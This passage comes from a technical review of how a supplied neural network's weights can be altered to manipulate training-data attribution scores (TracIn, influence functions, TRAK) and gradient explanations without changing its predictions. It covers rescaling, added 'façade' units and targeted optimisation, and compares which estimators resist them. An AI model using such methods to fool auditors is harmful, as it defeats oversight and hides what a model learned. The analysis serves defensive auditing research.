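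Only the rescaled network still worked after pruning. Pruning by the ranking from the original weights removed every head in the last layer, while pruning by the ranking from the rescaled weights kept two of them. So gradient size wasn't a reliable guide to which heads the network needed, even with the original weights.

This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and it occurred with the extreme constants. Constants between 0.5 and 2 produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points with a RoBERTa model on another task. With a RoBERTa model on film reviews, constants in that range changed the choice of heads but left the accuracies within 1 point of each other.

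Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce large imbalances. In eight public models, Kim found that constants between 0.837 and 1.077 would make the two sides of every pair equally large. But some software deliberately rescales networks before quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantisation works better when the weights in neighbouring layers have similar ranges. A company could therefore shift a model's influence scores by accident while compressing it.

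### From heads to examples

Kim mentions measuring the influence of training examples as one use of gradients, but the paper's experiments don't rank examples by influence. The closest experiments test gradient clipping. Private training methods limit how much any one example can affect the model by shortening every gradient longer than some threshold, so the software has to measure the length of each example's gradient.

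Rescaling with the extreme constants barely changed the order of the examples by gradient length. In tests on DistilBERT, the rank correlation between the order before and after rescaling averaged 0.998 and never fell below 0.991. But the typical gradient became about 3.5 times as long, so 19% of the examples crossed a fixed threshold.

This suggests that examples are much harder to reorder than heads, probably because a model's error varies a lot from one example to another. An example that the model gets badly wrong has a long gradient under any scaling, just as C always scores more than A.

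But the evidence is weak for influence scores, for two reasons. First, the squared length of a gradient is its dot product with itself, whereas an influence score multiplies the gradients of two different examples and can be negative. Second, Kim used a fixed spread of constants, chosen without regard to any example. It should not be expected to work as well as constants that a manipulator finds by searching for ones that favour the target example. Running that search on a trained network, with the dot product as the score, would take fairly little compute, because it needs no extra step to keep the output unchanged.

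### Earlier attacks on feature explanations

Researchers manipulated models to change their explanations several years before anyone tried to change influence scores this way. Those explanations concern features, such as the pixels in an image or the words in a sentence. Many of them use the input gradient, which measures how the output changes when the input does, whereas influence scores use parameter gradients.

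Rescaling has no effect on input gradients, because two networks with the same output on every input also have the same slope at every input. Kim confirmed this with an image classifier, where the input gradients before and after rescaling pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Manipulating an input gradient requires changing the function somewhere, even if only on inputs that never occur. Attacks on input gradients therefore keep predictions fixed in a looser sense than rescaling does.

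Heo, Joo and Moon tested their penalty method on image classifiers in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019). According to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020), the method can move the most relevant pixels to a different part of the image with only a very mild drop in accuracy.

The method would also work for influence scores if a deep network could satisfy an influence penalty without losing accuracy. Whether it can may depend on the kind of model. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) found in preliminary experiments that training language models directly to manipulate their explanations noticeably reduced their accuracy.

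#### Slopes that the data don't determine

Anders and colleagues aimed for a stricter result, keeping the model's outputs the same on the data. They illustrate it with a bank that decides on loans using a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. An input-gradient explanation would reveal the discrimination immediately. Now the bank adds a third feature, the tax that each applicant paid, which is always 40% of income. It then adds this to the model's total:

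$$1000\,(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax})$$

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so all decisions and probabilities stay the same. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-1000$ for tax, so gender looks irrelevant in the explanation.

Their theorem extends this to curved data. It assumes that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. Photographs, for example, are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Two models that agree on the data must have the same slope along the surface, but their slopes in all other directions can differ. If the surface has $d$ dimensions and the input has $D$, then for any target explanation there is another function that agrees with the original on all the data and whose explanation matches the target to within a mean squared error of $d/D$, after suitable scaling.

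Anders and colleagues trained networks on three sets of small images so that their explanations showed the number 42 regardless of the image. The mean squared difference between the original and manipulated networks' probabilities was around 0.001, or typically about 3 percentage points, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The experiments came fairly close to the theorem's result, in which the probabilities on the data stay exactly the same.

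The bank's trick does not change the influence scores. Its model is linear and gives each applicant the same probability as before, so the scores computed on the three features are also the same. The bank can choose the input gradient almost freely without changing the parameter gradients.

In a deep network, the loss's gradients with respect to the input and the weights are more closely connected. Let $W$ be the first layer's weights and $\delta$ the signal backpropagated to that layer. For an input $x$, the input gradient is $W^{\top}\delta$ and the weight gradient is $\delta x^{\top}$. The bank changes only $W$. A manipulation that changes $\delta$ would also change the parameter gradients, but it might change them for the target and its rivals alike.

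The theorem would carry over only if fixing the outputs on the data left the parameter gradients free enough to produce a chosen ranking. There is certainly some freedom. A network with 10 million parameters that sorts 60,000 images into ten classes has nine independent probabilities per image, or 540,000 in total. At least 9.46 million independent directions of parameter change therefore keep all of those probabilities fixed to first order. The theorem doesn't address whether moving in those directions can raise a particular example in the ranking.

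#### Adding a second network

Wang and colleagues kept the original language model unchanged and trained a small second network, which they call a façade, to have steep input gradients at irrelevant words while giving every answer nearly the same score. They merged the two by adding their outputs, so the original model determines the prediction and the façade dominates the gradient.

The merged model gave the same label as the original on 99% of film reviews, and on 98% of examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Yet the simplest gradient explanation ranked the first word of a review as the most important in 99.5% of cases, up from 8.3%. The attack was less effective on question answering, where the first word ranked highest in 49% of cases. Wang and colleagues also reused a façade from one task on another, where it hid a classifier's reliance on words such as "he"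 and "her".

The manipulation had little effect on one method, integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. This method picked the first word in 2.8% of film reviews, compared with 2.2% for the original model. A façade can be steep, but because its output always returns to nearly the same value, it adds little to the total over the whole path. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients, the figure rose to 47.8% on film reviews but only 5.6% on the sentence task.

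All these results concern gradients with respect to the input words. But of the three approaches, this one is the easiest to adapt to influence scores, because the two networks have separate parameters. The dot product of two parameter gradients is then the sum of a part from the original network and a part from the façade. The first part stays the same if the predictions do. Wang and colleagues didn't train their façade to shift influence scores, so a manipulator would need to train one whose parameter gradients are large and similar for the target and the test example, but small or dissimilar for the rivals.

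We can build such a façade into the two-unit network by setting all its weights back to 1 and adding a third unit, $b_3\,\text{relu}(3x_1)$, with $b_3=0$. The new unit adds nothing to the output for any input, but the gradient with respect to $b_3$ is 3 at A, 3 at the test input and 0 at B. A's score therefore rises from 2 to $2+3\times3=11$, and B's stays at 4.

Unlike rescaling, this addition changes the architecture, so an auditor who knew how many units the network should have would notice the extra one. Wang and colleagues' merged model is also larger than the original, though they chose the façade's size so that the result has the dimensions of BERT-large, a standard model, and runs with that model's ordinary code. A manipulator might avoid adding a unit by finding one that never activates on the data, setting its outgoing weights to zero and giving it new incoming weights. The network's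 output on the data would stay exactly the same.

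## Which estimators resist manipulation of the model?

No estimator that uses the supplied weights resists every kind of manipulation. Rescaling a network's weights so that its output stays the same on every input can reverse a TracIn ranking. This rescaling doesn't change scores from influence functions without damping or from TRAK without random projection, but practical versions of both methods include those steps. Estimators that retrain the model from scratch don't use the supplied weights, so changing those weights doesn't affect their scores.

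Most of the conclusions in this section are derived mathematically rather than tested. Yadav and colleagues tested influence functions on linear models and left other attribution tools to future work. There seems to be no published experiment that alters a model to shift its TracIn or TRAK scores. For deep networks, the evidence is the chain rule, a two-unit network small enough to check by hand, and Kim's experiments, which ranked attention heads instead of training examples. This evidence shows what can happen, but not how often it would happen.

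### TracIn from a single checkpoint

With one checkpoint, TracIn's dot product does not compensate for rescaling. In the two-unit network, rescaling the first unit by $c$ gives training example A a score of $s=c^2+1/c^2$, which exceeds B's score of 4 once $c$ passes about 1.93.

Many implementations save time by using only the last layer's gradients, as Liu and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. This makes the manipulation easier in the example, because more of B's lead over A came from the first layer, which this calculation leaves out. The last layer contains the outgoing weights, which give A a score of $c^2$ and B a score of 2, so $c=1.42$ is enough to put A ahead.

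One remedy is to undo the rescaling before computing scores. Kim balances each pair of weight blocks by choosing the constant that makes them equally large. This turns the weights 2 and 0.5 back into 1 and 1, and A's score back into 2. After balancing, the original and rescaled networks gave the same choice of heads in all 66 single-layer tests and all 14 pruning tests. Balancing should work equally well for TracIn, since it removes the rescaling itself. But it doesn't undo manipulations that change the network's outputs or add a unit.

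A manipulator may need such a change anyway. Rescaling cannot lift A above C, the example with the same input and a larger error. To do that, the manipulator could train the network with a penalty on the scores, as in the targeted method for linear models. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the summed test gradients and weighted training gradients from that method, the penalty for one checkpoint is $v_1^{\top}v_2$, and its gradient is

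$$H_1v_2+H_2v_1$$

where $H_1$ is the Hessian of the total test loss and $H_2$ that of the training loss with the same weights as $v_2$. For a single test example and a single training example, this is $H_{\text{test}}\,g_{\text{train}}+H_{\text{train}}\,g_{\text{test}}$.

The one-parameter model with $v_1=\theta+1$ and $v_2=2\theta$ confirms the formula. At $\theta=2$ it gives $1\times4+2\times3=10$, which is the slope of $2\theta^2+2\theta$ there.

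Each term is a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as long as a few ordinary gradients. The same penalty on influence functions first needs two inverse-Hessian products, each of which takes many Hessian-vector products. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) derives a similar expression for how influence functions respond when new training data move the parameters. It has the same two terms, with inverse Hessians inserted, and a third term for the change in the Hessian. The third term seems incomplete, because it includes the curvature of the new data but not the change in curvature as the parameters move. An attack on influence functions has to include that change.

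TracIn takes less computation to attack, but nobody has measured how well the attack works. Han and Tsvetkov trained BERT on a similar measure, which suggests the computation is feasible for a network of that size, but they didn't try to keep its predictions fixed.

### What earlier checkpoints add

TracIn was designed to use checkpoints from the whole training run. If the manipulator can alter only the last checkpoint, the others limit the effect. Liu and colleagues saved nine checkpoints on CIFAR-10, from epoch 30 to epoch 270. Suppose, unrealistically, that the two-unit network has the same gradients at nine checkpoints. B then leads by 2 at each of the eight unaltered checkpoints, so A has to make up 16 points at the last, which takes $c\approx4.5$ instead of 1.93.

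The learning rates strongly affect how much the last checkpoint counts. In Liu and colleagues' schedule, the final rate is a thousandth of the early one, so the last checkpoint has only about 0.03% of the total weight, and the manipulator would need $c\approx82$. Liu and colleagues also found that equal weights gave similar results, and they suggest ignoring the learning rate to keep the code simple. But equal weights raise the last checkpoint's share to 11%, so they are a poor choice if somebody might have altered that checkpoint.

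A manipulator can still reorder A and B when the score includes earlier checkpoints and the learning rates, because a rescaled score has no upper limit. The earlier checkpoints must also be genuine, because they give no protection if the manipulator supplies all nine checkpoints and rescales every one by the same constant.

People sometimes use only the last checkpoint. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does so for all its methods, including TracIn, to save computation, and cites an earlier paper that did the same. There seems to be no count of how common this is. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) treats the training epoch as an adjustable setting and notes that scores can be computed from an earlier checkpoint. This could let a supplier choose among rankings without altering any weights.

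### Ignoring the size of the error

Some estimators divide each gradient by its length, so the score is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. This caps every score at 1, which stops a single checkpoint or test example from dominating a sum. But it also removes an obstacle to manipulation, because a gradient's length partly depends on the model's error on that example, which the manipulator can't change while keeping the predictions the same.

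In the original two-unit network, A and B both have a cosine of 0.707 with the test gradient, because B's larger error no longer affects its score. Any rescaling of A's unit, up or down, puts A ahead. At $c=2$, the cosines are 0.825 for A and 0.566 for B. An example with an error of 0.001, which needed $c\approx63$ to overtake B under the dot product, now needs only the slightest imbalance. A still can't overtake C, because their gradients point in the same direction and their cosines are always equal.

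Yu and colleagues recommend a change that has a similar side effect. The gradient of the ordinary loss on a token contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct token, so tokens that the model predicts confidently contribute little. Replacing the loss with the negative log-odds removes this factor. Combining this change with counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In the two-unit network, the equivalent change is to ignore the residuals, which gives both A and B a dot product of 2 with the test example. A more accurate estimator may therefore be easier to manipulate.

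### Influence functions cancel rescaling without damping

Influence functions contain the inverse Hessian, which changes in the opposite way to the gradients. For a diagonal matrix of rescaling factors $D$, it becomes $DH^{-1}D$, so

$$(D^{-1}g_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,(DH^{-1}D)\,(D^{-1}g_{\text{train}})=g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{train}}$$

The rescaling cancels out, as does any other invertible linear change of the weights that preserves the output, including mixing the components of a LoRA adapter.

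For the two-unit network, we use the Gauss-Newton matrix, summed over A and B, as the Hessian. (Averaging instead would double the scores and act like doubling the damping.) This matrix is 4 × 4 but has rank 2, so it has no ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero, gives scores of 1 for A and 2 for B, whatever the value of $c$.

Adding a damping constant $\lambda$ changes the scores to

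$$\text{A: }\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\qquad\qquad\text{B: }\frac{4}{2+\lambda}$$

| Damping | A, original network | A, rescaled with $c=3$ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.989 | 1.905 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.695 | 0.667 |

A's score never reaches 1. With damping of $\lambda=0.1$, B's score is 1.905, so no rescaling of A's unit can reverse the order. Rescaling B's unit can only raise B's score, so it doesn't help either. A reversal becomes possible when $\lambda$ exceeds 2, the curvature in B's direction. At $\lambda=4$, rescaling A's unit by 3 is enough.

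As the damping $\lambda$ grows, the damped inverse approaches the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$, and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product, which is also TracIn's ranking from a single checkpoint. Increasing the damping therefore gradually changes the estimator from one that is unaffected by rescaling to one that is fully exposed to it.

A real network has both very flat and very steep directions, so a damping constant that is negligible in the steepest directions can easily be larger than the curvature in the flattest. Li and colleagues measured this spread for the features of ResNet-18, an image network. In the matrix that TRAK uses in place of the Hessian, the largest eigenvalue was about 270,000 times the smallest. Recent estimators still use damping. For example, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) inverts a Gauss-Newton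 matrix plus a constant on its diagonal.

A simple alternative is to increase each diagonal entry by the same percentage instead of adding the same constant to each. The added amounts then change with the rescaling just as the Hessian does, so the cancellation still holds. In the two-unit network, this gives A a score of $2/(2+\lambda)$ and B twice that, for any $c$.

An estimator that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix also cancels the effect of rescaling, since it divides each weight's contribution by that weight's curvature. In one of Kim's tests, this kind of normalisation restored the original top three heads. But neither of these two methods cancels the effect of mixing components in LoRA, because mixing doesn't preserve the diagonal.

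### When the data don't determine every weight

The pseudo-inverse cancels rescaling only if the training gradient and the test gradient both lie in the range of the Hessian, which is the space spanned by its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, training gradients always lie in the range, but a test gradient may not. In the earlier example with 10 million parameters and 60,000 images, the range has at most 540,000 dimensions, and there is no reason to expect a new image's gradient to lie entirely within it.

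A single ReLU unit with two inputs shows what can go wrong. Let

$$f(x)=b\,\text{relu}(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$$

with all weights equal to 1. The one training example has input $(1,0)$, the test example has input $(0,1)$, and both have a residual of 1. Their gradients are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and the undamped score is $\tfrac12$. After rescaling by $c$, the score is

$$\frac{c^4}{c^4+1}$$

At $c=2$ this score is 0.94. Another training example, whose score of 0.75 comes from a different part of the network, would rank above this one before the change and below it afterward, even though the estimator uses no damping and the model's output is the same on every input.

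A façade, which adds parameters with large gradients but no effect on the output, can also get past influence functions. Add to the original two-unit network a third unit,

$$b_3\,\text{relu}(11x_1+10x_2-10)$$

with $b_3=0$. The gradient with respect to $b_3$ is 1 at A, 0 at B and 11 at the test example. The undamped influence of A rises from 1 to $13/3\approx4.33$, while B's stays at 2. The trick is to choose a unit that responds to the test example far more strongly than to A. A unit that responds equally to both, such as $b_3\,\text{relu}(3x_1)$, raises A's dot product but leaves its undamped influence at 1.

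Cancelling rescaling also gives no protection against the targeted optimisation, which succeeded on linear classifiers that have no hidden units to rescale.

### Curvature one layer at a time

Large language models have too many weights for a full Hessian. Yu and colleagues write the usual shortcut as a sum over layers,

$$\sum_\ell \nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,H_\ell^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(z)$$

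where $H_\ell$ describes the curvature of layer $\ell$ alone. Without damping, rescaling cancels in each term separately if $H_\ell$ is invertible. In the two-unit network, each layer contributes 1 to A's score and 2 to B's for any $c$, so the totals are 2 and 4.

Damping breaks the cancellation here too. With $\lambda=4$ and $c=4$, A scores 0.815 and B scores 0.8. With $\lambda=0.1$, no rescaling reverses their order.

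EK-FAC, one of the estimators that Yu and colleagues compare, simplifies each layer's curvature further. The gradient of a layer's weights for one token is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the signals backpropagated to its outputs. An older method, K-FAC, therefore approximates the curvature by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one summarising the inputs and the other the signals. Rescaling the network changes each matrix along with its list, so K-FAC's influence scores stay the same as long as both matrices are invertible and there is no damping.

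EK-FAC adds a correction by remeasuring the curvature along the directions in which those two matrices are diagonal. If every unit in a layer has the same constant, this correction changes consistently and the cancellation holds. If the constants differ between units, the directions can change, so the results before and after the model is changed may differ even without damping. How much this would change a ranking in a real network is unknown.

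### TRAK and the random projection

Without the projection, rescaling changes the matrix that TRAK uses in place of the Hessian the same way it changes the Hessian. If this matrix is invertible, the scores stay the same, since the factor $1-p$ depends only on the probabilities.

The projection spoils this. On a rescaled network, projecting with the random matrix $P$ gives

$$P^{\top}D^{-1}g=(D^{-1}P)^{\top}g$$

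Applying TRAK to the rescaled network with the matrix $P$ is the same as applying it to the original network with $D^{-1}P$. Park and colleagues chose a projection that treats all weights equally on average. By rescaling the network, a manipulator can replace that projection with one that gives some weights more influence than others.

Suppose the projection adds the two-unit network's four gradient entries into one number, and the residual replaces $1-p$. With the honest weights, A scores 1 and B scores 2, the same as without a projection. With $c=4$, A scores 1.20 and B scores 1.13. Projecting to two numbers would generally prevent this, because two numbers are enough to keep the two training gradients distinct.

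Projections used in practice discard much more. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* uses 196,608 dimensions for GPT-2, less than 0.2% of the 124 million parameters in the model's smallest version.

Drawing the random projection matrix only after receiving the model would stop the manipulator from fitting the weights to that matrix. It wouldn't stop the manipulator from rescaling gradients, because a good random projection preserves the dot products of whatever gradients it is given, including rescaled ones. TRAK's last step, which sets small scores to zero, doesn't change the order of the scores that remain.

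Nobody seems to have tried the targeted optimisation on TRAK either, though it should be possible in principle. The matrix to invert is small enough to write out in full, and its inverse can be differentiated by the same rule as an inverse Hessian. But TRAK's features are gradients, so each optimisation step would need second derivatives of the network's output for the training examples.

### Averaging over several models

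TRAK's averaging across models helps if the manipulator doesn't supply all of them. In the example with the one-number projection, B leads A by 1 in an unmodified network, and no rescaling puts A ahead by as much as 1. Averaging a rescaled network with one unmodified network therefore keeps B first for any $c$. But if the manipulator rescales two of three networks, $c=7$ puts A first.

With TracIn, by contrast, A's score can grow without limit, and one altered checkpoint can outweigh any number of unaltered ones. TRAK's score is bounded because TRAK divides by the size of the training gradients. This bound holds in this example, but other data could give a looser one.

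TRAK loses much of this protection when it uses several checkpoints from one training run instead of separately trained models, because a single supplier would normally provide all the checkpoints. Park and colleagues found that this version works nearly as well and takes far less computation.

If the person computing the scores trains every model in the average from the original data, the calculation doesn't use the supplied weights. The same is true of influence functions averaged over several training seeds, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes. The scores then describe what models trained this way usually learn from the data. They may miss something peculiar to the supplied model, whether the cause is its random seed or manipulation.

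### How far to trust an honest TRAK ranking

Even without manipulation, TRAK's exact ranking is unreliable, though it does separate examples with a large influence from those with a small one. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) compare its scores with the true effect of leaving an example out of training, and find that replacing the network with a linear model can cause errors as large as the effect itself. The projection can also cause large errors, especially when it keeps few dimensions. The formula that avoids retraining adds only a small error.

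The projection narrows that separation. When it keeps $k$ of $d$ dimensions, Tong and colleagues' bounds are multiplied by $k/d$ for an example's influence on itself and by $\sqrt{k/d}$ for its influence on an unrelated example. If both bounds are tight, keeping 1% of the dimensions makes the self-influence scores 100 times smaller and the scores between unrelated examples 10 times smaller, so the ratio between them falls tenfold.

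A manipulator who only needs to move an example from 11th place to 10th may therefore need a change no larger than TRAK's ordinary error. Moving an unrelated example to the top should be harder to pass off as error. But the theory assumes that the model minimises the training loss, which a manipulated model may not do, and its main results require fewer parameters than training examples. Neither result rules out manipulating a large network.

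Li and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, an interval around each TRAK score that is meant to contain the score for any training data within a certain distance of the real data. The order of two examples is certified if their intervals don't overlap. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained ResNet-18, training only the 5,130 parameters in its last layer. They could certify no pairs using ordinary distances, but certified 68.7% using distances that account for the features' spread.

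This guarantee covers changes to the data but not to the model, because the intervals and the distances are both computed from the supplied model's gradients. If that model had been manipulated, the intervals would be centred on the manipulated scores, and the method might certify the wrong order.

### Estimators that retrain

Leave-one-out retraining and datamodels don't use the supplied network's weights, so rescaling the network, adding a silent unit to it or optimising its weights doesn't change their scores. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a model's output on a test example from which training examples the model was trained on. It is fitted to the outputs of thousands of models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and its coefficients are the influence scores.

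*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) also defines attribution in terms of the training procedure. The function $f_q(w)$ gives the output on a query $q$ after training with weight $w_i$ on each example $i$, and the influence of example $i$ is the derivative of $f_q$ with respect to $w_i$. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, so a manipulator who controls any of these can still affect the scores.

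The supplier can also manipulate a retraining estimate through the starting weights. Many models begin as somebody else's pretrained model, and an evaluator who repeats only the fine-tuning starts from the weights that the supplier provides. If those weights are the rescaled two-unit network with $c=2$, one small step on A lowers the test loss more than one on B does, so a one-step retraining estimate would rank A first. Longer training could strengthen or weaken the effect. Only retraining from independently chosen starting weights rules it out.

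Retraining doesn't protect against altered data either. Wang and colleagues tested influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley against attackers who change the data they contribute. The attackers didn't know which estimator the developer would use. Data Shapley averages an example's contribution over many possible training sets. One attack raised the attackers' share of the payments from 1.5% to 4.4% under Data Shapley and from 3.9% to 9.4% under TRAK. Another raised it from 1.1% to 2.2% under Data Shapley and from 1.6% to 4.1% under TRAK.

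### The estimators side by side

| Estimator | Manipulation | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions on linear models | Targeted optimisation | 64% to 88% of random targets reach first place, with accuracy at most 3 points lower | Experiment by Yadav and colleagues |
| Influence functions without damping | Rescaling | No change if both gradients lie in the Hessian's range | Derivation |
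| Influence functions with damping | Rescaling | The order can reverse if damping is large compared with the curvature | Derivation and two-unit network |
| Influence functions without damping | Silent unit | The order can reverse | Two-unit network |
| TracIn, one checkpoint | Rescaling | The order can reverse, and scores have no upper limit | Derivation and two-unit network |
| TracIn, one checkpoint | Penalty during training | Cheaper to compute than for influence functions, success rate unknown | Derivation |
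| TracIn, honest earlier checkpoints | Rescaling the last checkpoint | A reversal needs a larger constant | Two-unit network |
| Cosine of gradients | Rescaling | A slight imbalance can decide the order, but scores stay below 1 | Two-unit network |
| EK-FAC | Rescaling | Cancels only in special cases, size of the effect unknown | Derivation |
| TRAK without projection | Rescaling | No change if the matrix is invertible | Derivation |
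| TRAK with projection | Rescaling | The order can reverse, but honest models in the average limit the effect | Derivation and two-unit network |
| Retraining from an independent start | Any change to the supplied weights | No change | Follows from the definition |
| Data Shapley | Altered training data | The attackers' share of payments rises two- to threefold | Experiment by Wang and colleagues |

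## How small a parameter change is enough?

For most of the images that Yadav and colleagues targeted, moving the parameters a distance of at most 0.5 was enough. If that is a straight-line distance, 0.5 is equivalent to changing each of the CIFAR-10 model's 20,480 weights by 0.0035. No one seems to have measured the distance for a deep network, but the gradient of the scores gives a rough estimate. In both kinds of model, the distance doesn't reliably show whether anyone would notice the change.

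### Success and accuracy at different radii

Yadav and colleagues tried four manipulation radii, from 0.05 to 0.5. On all three datasets, and at each $k$ they plotted, a larger radius put more targets in the top-$k$ and lowered the model's accuracy. A larger radius allows every model that a smaller one does, so the best available attack is at least as strong. Accuracy falls because the original model is already close to the best the data allow, and most large changes to its parameters make it worse.

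The attack requires a larger loss of accuracy on some datasets than on others. Limiting the loss to 3 points rules out 29% of the successes at reaching first place on CIFAR-10, but only 6% on Pet.

These radii are upper limits on the distance needed. The attack loss doesn't reward a shorter move, and the full algorithm in the preprint's appendix clips any step that leaves the ball, so the search probably moves mostly along the ball's edge. A search with a radius of 0.5 will therefore tend to end almost 0.5 away from the honest model, even if a model 0.1 away would have worked. To find the smallest distance, one would have to shrink the radius for each target until the attack fails.

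Whether 0.5 is small depends on the length of the honest weight vector, which Yadav and colleagues don't give. The starting weights offer a rough comparison. By default, PyTorch, the software they used, draws each starting weight in a layer with 2,048 inputs uniformly between $-0.022$ and $0.022$.

| Model | Weights | Typical length at the start of training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
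| CIFAR-10 | 20,480 | 1.8 | 2.7% of that length | 27% |
| Pet | 75,776 | 3.5 | 1.4% | 14% |
| Caltech-101 | 206,848 | 5.8 | 0.9% | 9% |

Training usually increases the norm of the weights, so the true percentages are probably lower. In their conference abstract, Yadav and colleagues write of "small systemic perturbations", which fits the smallest radius better than the largest.

### A first-order estimate

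Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the score of the $k$-th example and the score of the target. A small step $\delta$ changes the gap by about $\nabla_\theta\Delta\cdot\delta$. Of all steps of a given length, the one directly against the gradient closes the gap fastest, so the least distance is about

$$\|\delta\|\approx\frac{\Delta}{\|\nabla_\theta\Delta\|}$$

In the two-unit network, for example, all weights are 1, and B leads A by 4 to 2 under the single-checkpoint dot product. The correct outputs for A, B and the test input are 0, $-1$ and 1. The gradient of the gap with respect to $a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2$ is $(-2,-2,8,8)$, which has length 11.7, so the estimated distance at which A overtakes B is $2/11.7\approx0.17$. When the weights move in that direction, A overtakes B at a distance of 0.24. The estimate is too low because the gap closes more slowly the further the weights move.

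For influence functions, the frozen-vector method computes the gradient of the gap in a single forward and backward pass, with a weight of 1 on the $k$-th example and $-1$ on the target.

Because the other scores move too, overtaking the example currently ranked $k$-th may not put the target in the top $k$. It is safer to compute the same ratio for every example ranked above the target and take the $k$-th largest. Suppose $k=2$ and the three examples above the target are at estimated distances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The target can leave one of them above it but must overtake the other two, which requires a distance of at least 0.2. The required distance may be larger, because a step that moves the target past one example can raise another's score.

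The gradient can matter more than the gap, which is why the lowest-ranked images are easier to promote than those in the middle.

#### When some outputs must stay fixed

A manipulator who has to keep certain outputs unchanged can use only part of the gradient. Let $J$ be a matrix with one row for each fixed output, containing that output's gradient with respect to the weights. The estimate becomes

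$$\|\delta\|\approx\frac{\Delta}{\|N\nabla_\theta\Delta\|},\qquad N=I-J^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{+}J$$

where $^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. Multiplying by $N$ removes every component of the gradient that would change a fixed output.

In the two-unit network, the outputs for A and B have gradients $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The gradient of the gap is $-2$ times the first plus 8 times the second, so $N$ removes all of it and the estimated distance is infinite. Yet rescaling the first unit by 1.93 closes the gap without changing any output. This moves the weights by 1.05, over four times as far as the unrestricted change.

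The estimate fails here because A's score after rescaling by $c$, $c^2+1/c^2$, has zero slope at its minimum, $c=1$. The estimate is usable if we start from a network already rescaled by 1.5, where A scores 2.69, the remaining gradient has length 2.2, and the estimated distance is 0.59, against a true distance of 0.46. An infinite estimate for a deep network can therefore be due only to the starting point. For a linear softmax model with fixed probabilities on all the training and test inputs, an infinite estimate is correct, because no move changes the scores.

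#### Flat directions

Influence functions can also change too abruptly for a first-order estimate, because they contain the factor $1/(h+\lambda)$ for a direction with curvature $h$ and damping $\lambda$. If $h+\lambda$ is 0.0001, raising $h$ by 0.0001 halves the factor, and lowering $h$ by 0.0001 makes it infinite.

Deep networks come close to this. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a most negative curvature of about $-5$ in its ResNet experiments, with damping of the order of 0.0001. Curvature is far below zero in some directions and close to zero in many others, so a tiny parameter change can push $h+\lambda$ through zero somewhere and flip the sign of a very large term. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, avoids the sign flip, but the scores can still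 change fast in flat directions.

### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

In the two-unit network, the smaller parameter change has the larger effect on the output. The step of 0.24 lowers the output for B from 1 to 0.69, while the rescaling moves the weights by 1.05 and leaves the output the same on every input. Rescaling by a factor of 100 would move the weights by 99 and still not change the output.

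After that last rescaling, $b_1$ is 0.01. Lowering it by 0.01 switches off the first unit and changes the output for A from 1 to 0. In the original network, switching off the unit requires a change of 1. So a limit of 0.05 would forbid a harmless change to one version and allow a destructive change to the other, even though both versions compute the same function. Dividing the distance by the length of the weights doesn't solve the problem, since rescaling changes that length too.

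A better measure of stealth compares the outputs directly. One choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. For a small step, its average over a list of inputs is about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which for a softmax classifier equals the Gauss-Newton matrix averaged over those inputs. Rescaling stretches the step and shrinks $F$ to match, so equivalent networks get the same answer.

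If $F$ is invertible, the smallest average divergence that closes the gap is about

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\,(\nabla_\theta\Delta)^{\top}F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\Delta}$$

Closing a gap twice as large therefore takes four times the divergence. In a large network, $F$ is usually not invertible, because the listed inputs don't determine every weight. If the gradient of the gap has a component along a direction where $F$ is zero, the manipulator can close the gap by moving in that direction, with no divergence to this order of approximation.

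An average can still hide a few large changes. Suppose a two-class model's probability for the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on 10 inputs out of 10,000. The average divergence is 0.0018, about the same as if the probability had moved from 0.60 to 0.63 on every input. Someone who cares about individual customers would also want to know the largest change and how many predicted labels flipped. The 3-point accuracy limit that Yadav and colleagues applied is also based on outputs, but it is a coarse measure.

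### How much do honest scores vary?

Rankings also change without manipulation. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity*, *F-INE* and several papers from 2026 measured this in different ways, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

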